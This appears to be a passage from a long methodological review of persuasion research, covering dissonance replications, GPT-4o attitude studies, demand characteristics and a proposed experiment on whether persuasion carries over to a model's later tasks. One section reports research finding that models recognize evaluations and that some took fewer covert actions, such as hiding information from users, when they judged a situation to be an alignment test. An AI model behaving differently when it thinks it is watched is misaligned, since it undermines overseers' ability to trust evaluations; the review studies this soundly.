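Later reviews found much smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) concluded that the effect was real but weak. Nearly half of the studies they reviewed showed no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger (1999) attributed the mixed results to several processes that can work for or against the technique. It works best when people carry out the first request instead of only agreeing to it, and when the second request continues the first. It can backfire when the same person makes the second request right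 after the first.

The evidence for the self-image explanation is also weaker than that for the effect. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) found that a first request could make people rate themselves as more helpful without making them more likely to comply with the next one. If that's right, something else causes the extra compliance, perhaps a habit of saying yes.

### The choice effect in 39 laboratories

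For decades, researchers treated the effect of free choice in induced-compliance experiments as settled. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues retested it in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), starting from a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper on a campus alcohol ban. That experiment had found a choice effect of d = 2.40 with ten people per group, while meta-analyses had put the effect in such experiments at 0.81 or 0.51.

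Laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and 3,822 remained in the main analysis after exclusions that the researchers had mostly fixed in advance. Most students learned that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. The experimenters then assigned them at random to one of three tasks:

- They could write arguments for the rise, after the experimenter had stressed that it was completely up to them.
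- They had to write the same arguments, on the experimenter's plain instruction to begin.
- They could suggest other policies for a future committee, with the same stress on choice. This was the neutral essay.

Most had already given their opinion of the rise in a survey at least a week earlier. The table shows averages on 9-point scales, except for the last column, which uses a 5-point scale.

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Favored the rise afterward | Change since the survey | Felt conflicted |
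|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the rise, with choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| For the rise, without choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay, with choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who were told the choice was theirs felt freer to refuse, but this made no difference to their final opinions (d = −0.03, 95 percent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Writing arguments for the rise had a small effect compared with writing the neutral essay (d = 0.26 for the final opinion and 0.31 for the change). Those who argued for the rise moved one point towards it but were still firmly against it, and students who wrote the neutral essay moved nearly half as far.

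The main analysis by Vaidis and colleagues also included people who had refused the task or argued for their own side. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people, sometimes about a fifth of a group. These people probably have the firmest opinions and tend to be more common where refusing is easier, so dropping them makes the choice group look more changeable than it was. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of their 71 students, all from the two paid groups. In the replication, excluding people who refused or argued for their own side didn't change the conclusion.

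If choice didn't move the opinions, one possible explanation is that inconsistency alone causes dissonance, which was arguably Festinger's original view. Both groups that argued for the rise did feel more conflicted and uncomfortable than the neutral group, which supports this explanation. But those who felt most conflicted were the least favorable to the rise afterward. If the effect had worked through feelings of conflict, holding those feelings constant should have narrowed the gap between the essay groups. Instead, the gap widened from 0.46 to 0.63 points.

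Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort as evidence against self-perception, which doesn't involve any. This conclusion seems premature, since a student could dislike writing the essay and separately infer an opinion from having written it.

A third explanation is self-persuasion. Students who spend up to five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing. This fits the finding that people's views shifted equally with and without choice, and it requires neither discomfort nor any inference about oneself. The design can't confirm it, because no group read someone else's arguments for the increase.

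### Did the students without a choice feel free anyway?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend dissonance theory, pointed out that the 4.44 in the table is near the middle of the scale, so students who were supposed to feel that they had no choice felt fairly free. If moderate freedom is enough to produce dissonance, both groups would have felt it, and no difference between them would appear. Pauer, Linne and Erb suggested that students arrive with a sense of choice because modern consent forms stress that participation is voluntary. They also reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the rise, those who felt freer were more favorable to it.

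Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), replying for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*, accepted that the group without choice felt more choice than usual. But nine earlier studies had found even higher levels, and researchers still interpreted those results as support for the theory. The team also warned that the reanalysis is correlational. Students with strong opinions may have felt less free when writing against those opinions and also changed them less.

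The two objections are hard to reconcile. If attitude change grows steadily with felt freedom, as the reanalysis assumes, then the replication should have found a difference in attitude change, because the two groups differed in felt freedom by d = 0.77. Even a quarter of the 0.51 from the smaller meta-analysis would lie outside the replication's confidence interval. The first objection therefore requires a threshold above which more felt freedom makes no difference. Some dissonance researchers have held that view, but a threshold would not produce the steady relation that Pauer and colleagues found.

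Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, that the essays were too long, and that the short filler task at the start had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answer the last point well, arguing that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a filler task can erase would rarely occur in ordinary life. Their reply about the pandemic is weaker. They argue that misplaced blame should have erased the effect of the essay too, but it would have erased only an effect produced by dissonance, not one produced by self-persuasion.

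Sleegers and colleagues' best evidence concerns 104 earlier studies of this kind, which had a median of 13.5 people per group. None was preregistered. By a rough calculation, studies with groups of that size would detect an effect of d = 0.43, about the average in social psychology, only one time in five. Many failed studies may well have gone unpublished. As they say themselves, this doesn't refute dissonance theory, because researchers have tested it in other ways.

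### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran, Harmon-Jones and colleagues (2025) used the same design with a language model in *Kernels of Selfhood*. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers told the model it could choose which kind to write but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then introduced a task they described as unrelated and told the model not to base its answers on the previous one. The model rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on 7-point scales.

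The ratings still matched the essays' positions. They averaged 1.04 after praise, 0.00 after the statistics essay and −1.03 after criticism, measured in standard deviations from the overall average.

The second study had 900 runs and also tested the effect of choice. Half of the runs used the "freely choose" wording, and the other half used a plain demand for one kind of essay.

| Essay | Demanded | Nominally chosen |
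|---|---|---|
| Praise of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticism of Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between praise and criticism was d = 3.2 when the researchers demanded the essay and d = 4.2 when they offered a choice. For critical essays alone, choice made only a small difference (d = 0.25), and the difference was not quite significant on the numerical ratings without the written answers. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to choice also slightly raising ratings of Putin in general. Their table supports this explanation, since choice added about 0.29 to the effect of praise and 0.27 to the effect of criticism when each is measured against the statistics essay in the same column.

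Their description of these effects as enormous by human standards is misleading, because the standard deviation in d measures something different here. In a human study it measures how much people differ from one another, and in this one it measures how much one model's answers vary from run to run. GPT-4o gives much the same answer every time, so even a modest shift produces a huge d. A more informative result is that the gap between praise and criticism was about a third larger when the model had a choice, which means three quarters of that gap was there without one.

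Criticizing Putin moved GPT-4o's ratings as far as praising him did, which is also odd for a dissonance effect. Dissonance requires an essay that contradicts the writer's opinion, so if the model started with a low opinion of Putin, criticizing him should have caused no conflict. Either the model began without a leaning or the process doesn't depend on contradiction.

Lehr and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model with praise in its context window will tend to produce more praise. They thought this could explain the results of the first study but not the effect of choice, because they expected the tendency to be the same whether or not the model had a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 of the essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely reduced the effect of choice. They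 concluded that GPT-4o had developed "some functional analog" of the human sense of self, but denied that this implied consciousness.

### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, added the missing group, though only for the language model. They repeated the first study three times. In half of the conditions GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in the other half the essay was part of the user's message. They ran the study in the chat interface, then through the API, then with the whole exchange in one block of text that labeled each part as the user's or the model's. All three times, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed the content of the essay, whether GPT-4o had written it or the user had supplied it.

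This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't require the model to commit itself to anything. Authorship could still matter, since the shift could occur in both cases but be larger in one. A similar result in people wouldn't refute dissonance either, because people can be persuaded both by essays they read and by essays they write. More importantly, Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so they have no data on choice. They argue instead that everything a model does depends on its context window, including any response to an offer of choice, and that small arbitrary changes of wording are known to have large effects on models.

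Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also said that their new data invalidated the critics' evidence. But that evidence is about who wrote the essays, and even if GPT-4o were more affected by its own essays than by a user's, that would not explain why one way of requesting essays had more effect than another.

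Both sides of the debate about the choice effect overlook that the words offering a choice are also in the context window, so there was no reason to expect a text predictor to ignore them. In ordinary writing, people who volunteer praise probably go on to praise more than people who are told to praise. A model that has learned this pattern would give higher ratings after a "chosen" essay even if it had no need to be consistent with itself.

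Unlike the demand, the offer also mentioned both kinds of essay and gave a reason for preferring one, so the two requests differed in more than how much freedom they gave. Running the same two requests 150 times per group reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but it can't show whether another pair of requests would give the same result.

### When the pattern matches

*Kernels of Selfhood* argues roughly as follows. People change their own opinions more when they choose to argue for a position than when they are ordered to, and all the major theories attribute this difference to the person's sense of self. GPT-4o shows the same difference, so it must have something that works like a self.

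The replication undermines the first step. Lehr and colleagues present the human choice effect as established, citing among other works the commentary by Pauer and colleagues on its failed replication. Choice had no detectable effect in nearly 4,000 students but a clear effect in GPT-4o. If the replication is right, the model did not reproduce how people behave in this experiment, but it may have reproduced how people, including psychologists, write about choice.

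The last step would be doubtful even if the human effect were solid, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, using simulated people run on the language model Gemma 2. They gave one set of characters a reasoning procedure based on dissonance. A second set looked only for threats to their view of themselves as moral and competent, and a third worked out their attitudes from their behavior, as Bem proposed. All three reproduced the classic result of the peg-turning experiment, along with two others, so a reader could not tell from the ratings alone which procedure had produced them. Characters without any procedure showed no attitude change.

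We can't conclude much from this about which theory is true of people, because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the simulated settings by hand until the effects appeared reliably. But it does show that a match between a model's ratings and a textbook result is weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

The conclusion that GPT-4o has no self also needs evidence. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object to dismissing models as "just" next-word predictors without saying which capacity they lack and showing that they lack it. By that standard, Cummins and colleagues have shown that the shift in ratings doesn't require a self, but not that GPT-4o lacks anything like one.

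The outcome measured matters more to the question of carry-over than this dispute does. GPT-4o wrote an essay about Putin and then rated him, so the study measured its stated stance on the essay's subject. Neither team gave the model anything to do afterward. In a language-model version of Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, the model would grant a small request on one subject, and researchers would then record how it handled a larger request on another.

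## From the laboratory to ordinary life

The Californians whom Freedman and Fraser asked to put up a large sign did not know they were in an experiment, but most subjects in persuasion research do. They sign a consent form, they often state their opinion before and after the message, and someone arranges for them to hear it. Any of these can create a change that would not occur in ordinary life, or hide one that would.

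### Good subjects

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) gives a small example of how readily people follow instructions in an experiment. An experimenter asked several acquaintances for a favor and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically responded to the same instruction by asking "Where?"

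Orne also wanted to test whether hypnosis gives more control over people than an ordinary experiment does, so he needed a task that people who weren't hypnotized would refuse or soon give up. He asked people to add up random digits, gave them about 2,000 sheets with 224 additions on each, and took away their watches. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up waiting for them to stop. People kept going for hours even when they had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, and afterward they said it must be a test of endurance. Although these were informal trials with three or four people per group, they suggest that someone who signs a petition in a laboratory may be doing it mainly because a researcher asked.

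Orne thought that subjects want a study to succeed, so they try, often unknowingly, to work out its purpose and act in ways that support it. He called the cues that convey the purpose "demand characteristics". They include campus rumors, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Many persuasion experiments give a test twice with a treatment in between, and Orne wrote that in this design "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

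One of his experiments tested whether such cues could produce symptoms by themselves. Researchers were then studying sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. Orne's subjects went through the usual precautions, including release forms and a red panic button, and then spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Ten others spent four hours in the same room without the button, after hearing that they were control subjects. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected from deprivation research. Only six of the differences were significant, at a lenient 10 percent level, but a combined test gave p = .001.

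### Telling people the hypothesis

If people try to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, telling them the hypothesis should make the measured effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five well-known political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people. In one, people chose between news items from sources such as Fox News and MSNBC, and they usually prefer a source friendly to their own party. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no information about the purpose, a hint or the full hypothesis. In another version, people read either the usual prediction or the opposite one, with a reason for it.

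None of this information made the effects reliably larger. The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. In samples from a commercial survey company, it made no detectable difference. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that the old worry is probably exaggerated for survey experiments, and that much of the effort researchers put into hiding their hypotheses may be unnecessary.

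The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) suggests that revealing the hypothesis may have had no effect because people weren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks give this some support. Without being told the hypothesis, 33 percent of people could pick it from a list afterward. In the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. Suppose a statement makes 15 percent of people newly aware of the hypothesis, and the treatment effect among them grows by 10 points. The average effect then grows by 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. Inattention is a good reason to worry less about demand characteristics in online surveys, but not in subjects who read everything.

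Orne also suspected that the most powerful cues convey a study's purpose without making it obvious, because people who are fully aware of what the researcher expects tend to overcorrect in an effort to be honest. The only borderline result in the first two surveys was consistent with this, as people explicitly told the hypothesis of the news experiment were slightly less likely to confirm it, but the effect didn't recur in the second survey. The hint was closer to the kind of cue Orne meant, but it raised correct guesses by only five or six points.

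Some people guess the purpose without help. Among people given no information about it, those who identified the hypothesis of one experiment showed a 6-point larger effect in the next (standard error 4 points). Taken at face value, this difference would inflate a typical effect of 18 points by two or three points. When Mummolo and Peterson subtracted three points from each of 40 effects from other survey experiments, only two lost statistical significance.

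They concede that a bias of this size could matter in studies of very small effects, and carry-over to unrelated behavior is probably a very small effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) shifted people's beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks, then used the responses to calculate bounds on the effect of demand. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. That is much smaller than the half a standard deviation by which a good message moves opinions, but it is nearly as large as the 0.15 expected for a matched act if the correlation is .30, and about six times the 0.02 estimated for the woman's diabetes search.

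### Questions that change behavior

Asking people whether they will do something can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the question-behavior effect. In one study, 26 percent of students who had been asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of those who had not been asked. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests with about 55,000 people and found an average effect of d = 0.24. Small studies with large effects were overrepresented, and a correction for missing studies reduced the average to 0.15. By a rough conversion, if 20 percent of people would do something anyway, asking them would raise the share to about 28 percent, or about 25 percent after the correction.

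| Type of study | Tests | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in the laboratory | 44 | 0.38 |
| Behavior in the field | 72 | 0.17 |
| Students | 76 | 0.31 |
| Non-students | 27 | 0.12 |
| Objective measure of behavior | 76 | 0.25 |
| Self-reported behavior | 38 | 0.19 |
| Risky or undesirable behavior | 18 | −0.05 |

The effect is at least as large when researchers check records or observe people as when people report their own behavior, so self-reporting alone does not explain it. It shrinks with time, and it is less than half as large in the field as in the laboratory.

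Researchers usually ask everyone in a persuasion experiment the same questions, which cancels out the question-behavior effect only if the questions affect everyone equally. One explanation of the effect is that a question brings a person's attitude to mind, which makes the attitude more likely to guide behavior. If so, a question would push the woman away from signing a privacy petition after her colleague has persuaded her, and push an unpersuaded neighbor toward signing it. The gap between the groups would then be wider than if nobody had asked. One study in the review found that questions reduced a behavior among people who disliked it. But across all the tests, Wood, Conner and colleagues found little support for this explanation or any of its main rivals, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

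All the tests in the review paired a question with a behavior on the same subject, so they don't show whether asking for an opinion on privacy changes what people do about diabetes. Surprisingly, the effect of asking was no larger when the question specified the action, target, context and time of the behavior more exactly. This compatibility makes answers better predictors of behavior, but it does not seem to increase the influence of asking.

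### Questions that change the effect of a message

Asking people's opinions before a message, known as a pretest, can also change the message's effect. It may alert people to what is coming, as Orne feared, which would exaggerate the effect. It may also commit them to an answer they are then reluctant to abandon, which would shrink it.

In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon described a design that can detect either. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, and the teaching glossary *Solomon four-group design* lists what each group receives. The invented results below show average agreement on a 7-point scale.

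| Group | Opinion question first | Message | Agreement afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 4.4 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 4.0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 5.0 |
| 4 | No | No | 4.0 |

The message raised agreement by 0.4 among people who had answered a pretest question and by 1.0 among people who hadn't, so the pretest reduced the message's effect by 0.6. Comparing groups 2 and 4 shows that the question had no effect by itself. A researcher who ran only the first two groups would have concluded that the message was weak, but in ordinary life, where nobody asks the question first, it would have been more than twice as effective.

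The design doesn't show why the question mattered, and it needs many people. With four equal groups, the estimate of how the pretest changes the message's effect has twice the standard error of the estimate of the message's average effect. An experiment needs about 126 people to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting that a pretest cuts the effect from 0.5 to 0.25. This is probably one reason researchers more often ask the question well in advance, as Vaidis and colleagues did in their replication, or leave it out. They can leave it out because random assignment already makes the groups similar on average.

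### The unrelated second study

The woman may also wonder what connects the two tasks if the same researcher argues with her about privacy and then has her look up diabetes treatments. In carry-over experiments, researchers therefore often tell participants that the second task belongs to a different study, and support this story with a different experimenter, room or consent form. Chaiken's caller, who claimed to be running a campus survey, served the same purpose.

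A cover story can fail because people don't believe it. Orne noted that college students were so used to psychologists hiding their purposes that they distrusted even honest ones. One told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Researchers usually check by asking afterward whether anyone saw a connection, but Orne thought such checks were unreliable because of what he called a "pact of ignorance". Subjects know that admitting suspicion may spoil their data, and the researcher doesn't want to lose the data, so neither has much reason to pursue the question. When interviewers began with an open question and refused to accept "I don't know", most students turned out to have definite ideas about the hypothesis.

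Discarding suspicious subjects can also leave the two groups no longer comparable. A persuasive conversation is more conspicuous than a chat about recipes, so more people in the persuaded group may see through the cover story and be dropped. Even a cover story that everyone believes hides only the link between the tasks. People still know that the second task is research, and may work at it as diligently as Orne's subjects worked at their additions.

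Orne suggested a different kind of check, in which researchers describe the whole procedure to people who do not go through it and ask them to answer as though they had. If their answers match those of the real subjects, demand characteristics could explain the result. A match doesn't prove that they do, since people may be good at predicting how a message would affect them.

### Hovland's comparison

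Even an experiment free of these problems may say little about ordinary life. In 1959 Carl Hovland, who had helped study the army films, compared two kinds of research on persuasion. Experiments often found that a message changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience. Surveys of the public found much less. In one well-known study of the 1940 American presidential campaign, the campaign had converted only about 5 percent of voters. Hovland did not think that either method was wrong. He argued that they measured different things:

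- In an experiment, everyone hears the message. In ordinary life, people choose what to read and watch, and they mostly choose what they already agree with.
- Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes. Surveys may measure them weeks later, after the effect has faded and people have talked to friends who disagree.
- Experimenters often pick issues that people have barely thought about, because they want to see some change. Surveys tend to ask about issues that matter to people, such as whom to vote for.
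- The message in an experiment often comes from a teacher or in a classroom, which lends it authority.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the first two differences alone could matter. Suppose a message persuades 40 percent of people who disagree with it. In ordinary life, 30 percent of the public come across it, a third of those disagreed beforehand, and half of those it persuades return to their earlier view within a month. After that month, 2 percent of the public will still be persuaded (0.30 × 1/3 × 0.40 × 1/2).

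Hovland's comparison couldn't test his explanations because the experiments and surveys differed in all these ways at once. Field experiments do better because they randomly assign real messages and measure their effects on people in ordinary surroundings.

### Campaigns and conversations on the doorstep

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and visits on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day did change opinions when researchers measured them right away, but the effects faded before the vote. Contact also had an effect when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify persuadable voters.

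This fits Hovland's account, because in a general election most people have a party, have heard the arguments and care about the result. But the zero applies only to whom people vote for. Visits from canvassers do get more people to vote, much as the AI persuaders in the petition experiments got existing supporters to sign.

Two years earlier, the same researchers had found that a short conversation can have a lasting effect. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016), canvassers in Miami talked to voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people and asked them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. Control voters talked with a canvasser about recycling. Voters in the first group became more favorable to transgender people, by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and were still more favorable three months later. They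 also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing an advertisement opposing it.

Here too, the researchers used a cover story. To keep voters from connecting the surveys with the canvassing, they mailed invitations to a series of online surveys that did not mention it. Of the 68,378 voters invited, 1,825 completed the first survey, and 501 of those came to the door. The comparison between the two conversations is fair because the researchers assigned voters to them at random. But the result describes only the 0.7 percent of invited voters who completed the first survey and came to the door.

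The follow-up surveys may also have helped the effect last. Voters could state their new opinion after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and in Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis, stating an opinion repeatedly made it come to mind more quickly. Although both groups answered the same surveys, only one had a new opinion to repeat. The experiment measured what voters said, so it supports the claim that a change in opinion can last outside the laboratory, but it provides little evidence about whether that change affects what people do.

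In later experiments with 6,869 voters, the same pair found that similar conversations reduced prejudice for at least four months, but by only 0.08 standard deviations. Effects often shrink between a striking first result and a larger follow-up study, and trials of "nudges" show why.

### Academic and government trials

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American organizations that test nudges for governments. The government trials covered 23 million people, and the researchers had the results of every trial, published or not.

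| | Academic journals | Government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

Both kinds of trial measured whether people took up something such as a benefit or a vaccination, so the difference in their results is not mainly a gap between what people say and what they do. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 percent of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges.

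Small trials make the bias from selective publication worse. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.5 percentage points, and a trial estimates the effect with a standard error of 2 points. An increase is statistically significant only if the estimate is above about 3.9 points. If journals publish only significant increases, every published estimate is at least two and a half times too large, even if no researcher made a mistake.

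Most nudges aren't meant to change opinions, so the exact ratio doesn't transfer to persuasion. But the same mechanism inflates published persuasion effects, because persuasion experiments have also been small and journals have preferred significant results. This is another reason to treat the 0.38 change in behavior in Sheeran and colleagues' review of health experiments as an upper estimate.

### The opening question in a language model

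Asking about a stance at the start causes a worse problem with language models than with people. A person who answered a survey last week has probably forgotten the wording. A model in a single conversation still has the question and its answer in the context window when it reaches the later task, and it may stay consistent with that answer.

Several results already point to effects of this kind. Jeong and colleagues' stance test often shifted models' positions even without a persuasion tactic. Telling a model to ignore earlier text is not a dependable remedy. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that rating Putin was unrelated to the essay it had written, but its ratings still followed the essay. This was the simplest form of the second-study cover story, and it failed because the first task was still in the model's context.

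But the problem is also easier to remove with a model, because a researcher can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, as in the proposed test for a sleeper effect, whereas a person can't forget a question on request. Answering also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the question-behavior effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless a memory system has stored the earlier answer.

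Demand characteristics more broadly are probably a worse problem with models than with people. Mummolo and Peterson's results were reassuring partly because many people did not take in the hypothesis even when it was in front of them. A model processes the whole prompt, and its developers have trained it to do what the text asks. Jeong and colleagues in effect stated the hypothesis when they told agents to act consistently with a belief. Models have probably also been trained on many published descriptions of psychologists' classic experiments, which are a counterpart to Orne's campus rumors.

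### Models that recognize a test

Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real conversations and tasks. They asked models how likely each one was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real case, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both Gemini and the humans were better at recognizing tests in which an AI agent carried out a task with tools, the kind used in carry-over experiments. The models also did far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

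Those models date from the first half of 2025, and their successors may well be better at recognizing tests. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it is looking up diabetes treatments.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test changes behavior. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). They also presented evidence that this recognition was a cause of the better behavior. Mummolo and Peterson found no comparable effect in people they did not pay.

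If a model recognizes a persuasion experiment as a test, it is hard to predict which way its behavior will be biased. A model that thinks it is being tested for giving way too easily might hold its position more firmly than it would with a real user, while one that thinks it is being tested for open-mindedness might give way sooner. Recognition is a worse problem than the opening question, because copying a conversation doesn't make it look any less like a test.

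Unlike Orne's subjects, a model can be checked for suspicion without a leading question, because a researcher can search its written reasoning, and it has no data to protect by pretending to be naive. But the search finds only the suspicion that the model writes down. Orne's check with people who imagine the procedure is less useful for a model, because if the model predicts its own answers correctly, the reason may be that the same parameters produced both the prediction and the answers.

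### One topic at a time

The test prompts in these experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that parallel Hovland's list. Jeong and colleagues' agents had a brief exchange on one subject, then a clearly announced change of topic. Real users may argue with a model on and off for an hour while asking it to fix code and plan a trip, and they rarely say when they are done with a subject.

Some of the differences Hovland described between the laboratory and ordinary life are smaller for a language model, or disappear. An experiment with captive listeners misrepresents people, who can normally turn off the television, but a model processes whatever the user types, both in an experiment and in ordinary use. Delay also matters less, as long as the conversation stays in the model's context window.

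The choice of issues is as much of a problem as it was in 1959. Geng and colleagues chose dilemmas and requests on which two models disagreed, and Wang and Koch used moral dilemmas without agreed answers. Such issues leave room for views to change, as the unfamiliar topics of the early experiments did. A result about street artists' permits may not apply to matters on which developers train models hard, such as refusing dangerous requests.

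It is unclear whether longer and more varied conversations would weaken the effect or strengthen it. Unrelated text may dilute the persuasion, but in Geng and colleagues' debates, the models' behavior changed substantially more often after ten rounds than after two, which suggests that short tests could underestimate the effect of hours of argument. Field evidence would settle this. A counterpart to the canvassing experiments would randomly vary an earlier exchange in real users' conversations and record how the model handles a later task, but no such study seems to have been published.

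Selective reporting could be worse with language models than in human research because trials are so quick to run. A researcher who wants to know whether persuasion affects a model's web searches can try twenty wordings in an afternoon and write up the one that worked. The researcher can also run thousands of trials and avoid the small samples that inflate published nudge effects, but readers still wouldn't know about the other nineteen wordings. DellaVigna and Linos could measure the distortion in the nudge literature only because the two government organizations had kept a record of every trial.

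## Designing the experiment for a language model

Experiments on language models have tested the parts of carry-over separately. Jeong and colleagues gave agents unrelated tasks but mostly measured how much work they did, and Wu and colleagues compared opposite beliefs but instilled them through training instead of argument. One experiment could combine these parts with the safeguards of the human research. It wouldn't have to reproduce the results from people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that when AI behavior is itself the subject, a departure from the human finding is also informative.

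### The conversations

The researcher starts with about 30 disputed topics, including online privacy, and writes a claim for each side. She then asks fresh copies of the model many times for its stance on each topic and keeps the topics on which its answers vary.

The experiment needs topics on which the model can be persuaded, because a message that doesn't move the model can't show whether persuasion carries over. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models fill the blank in a sentence 100 times. The models then chose between words after reading the supposed answers of other participants. When ten participants gave a word that the model had sometimes written itself, it chose that word 49 percentage points more often than when it answered alone. When the word had a very different meaning from the model's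 favorite, the increase was zero. Results from topics chosen this way won't apply to matters on which the model never wavers.

For each topic, the researcher assigns every run to one of four groups:

- Toward the view: over ten exchanges, a scripted speaker argues that people should look after their own privacy.
- Toward the opposite view: the same speaker argues for regulation, in messages of the same number and length.
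- Neutral: the speaker talks for ten exchanges about something on which nobody takes sides.
- None: the model goes straight to the task.

Ten exchanges are better than one or two, because the models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* changed their behavior more as the conversation got longer.

The most important control is a conversation that pushes the model in the opposite direction with the same amount of argument and pressure, so that only the direction differs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends controls that can rule out a plausible but mundane explanation, and gives as an example an Anthropic experiment that changed only whether a supposed user was on the free or the paid tier. The researcher should also vary which side of a topic counts as "yes", because *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that moving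 simulated agents from yes to no was not simply the reverse of moving them from no to yes.

The researcher should write perhaps ten neutral conversations, on subjects such as recipes, train timetables and bridges, and report how much their effects differ, because even neutral text can shift a model's answers in one direction. After Wu and colleagues trained models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose answers expressing the belief "I am worthy" 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

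The researcher pretests strong and weak arguments of the same length on other copies of the model, then uses strong ones in half of the persuasive conversations and weak ones in the other half. Strong arguments should shift the model's stance further while applying about the same pressure. If the stance affects later conduct, they should shift conduct further too. This is stronger evidence than comparing runs in which the model happened to give way with runs in which it didn't, though strong and weak arguments could still differ in some other way that affects conduct.

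### The tasks

Each topic needs several tasks at each distance from the persuasion. For privacy they might include these:

- Matched: the agent works for a charity and must decide whether to add the charity's name to an open letter that supports a privacy law.
- Neighboring: a user asks the agent to choose a messaging app for her family and set it up.
- Unrelated: a user asks for a report on treatments for type 2 diabetes.
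- Unrelated control: a user asks the agent to fix a program that sorts dates incorrectly.

A broader belief in self-reliance could connect privacy with diabetes, but not with sorting dates. To check that their tasks were unrelated to the persuasive claims, Jeong and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The average similarity between a claim and its task was 0.023, compared with 0.110 for tasks they knew were related. The low score shows that the claims and tasks were about different things, but a principle could still connect them.

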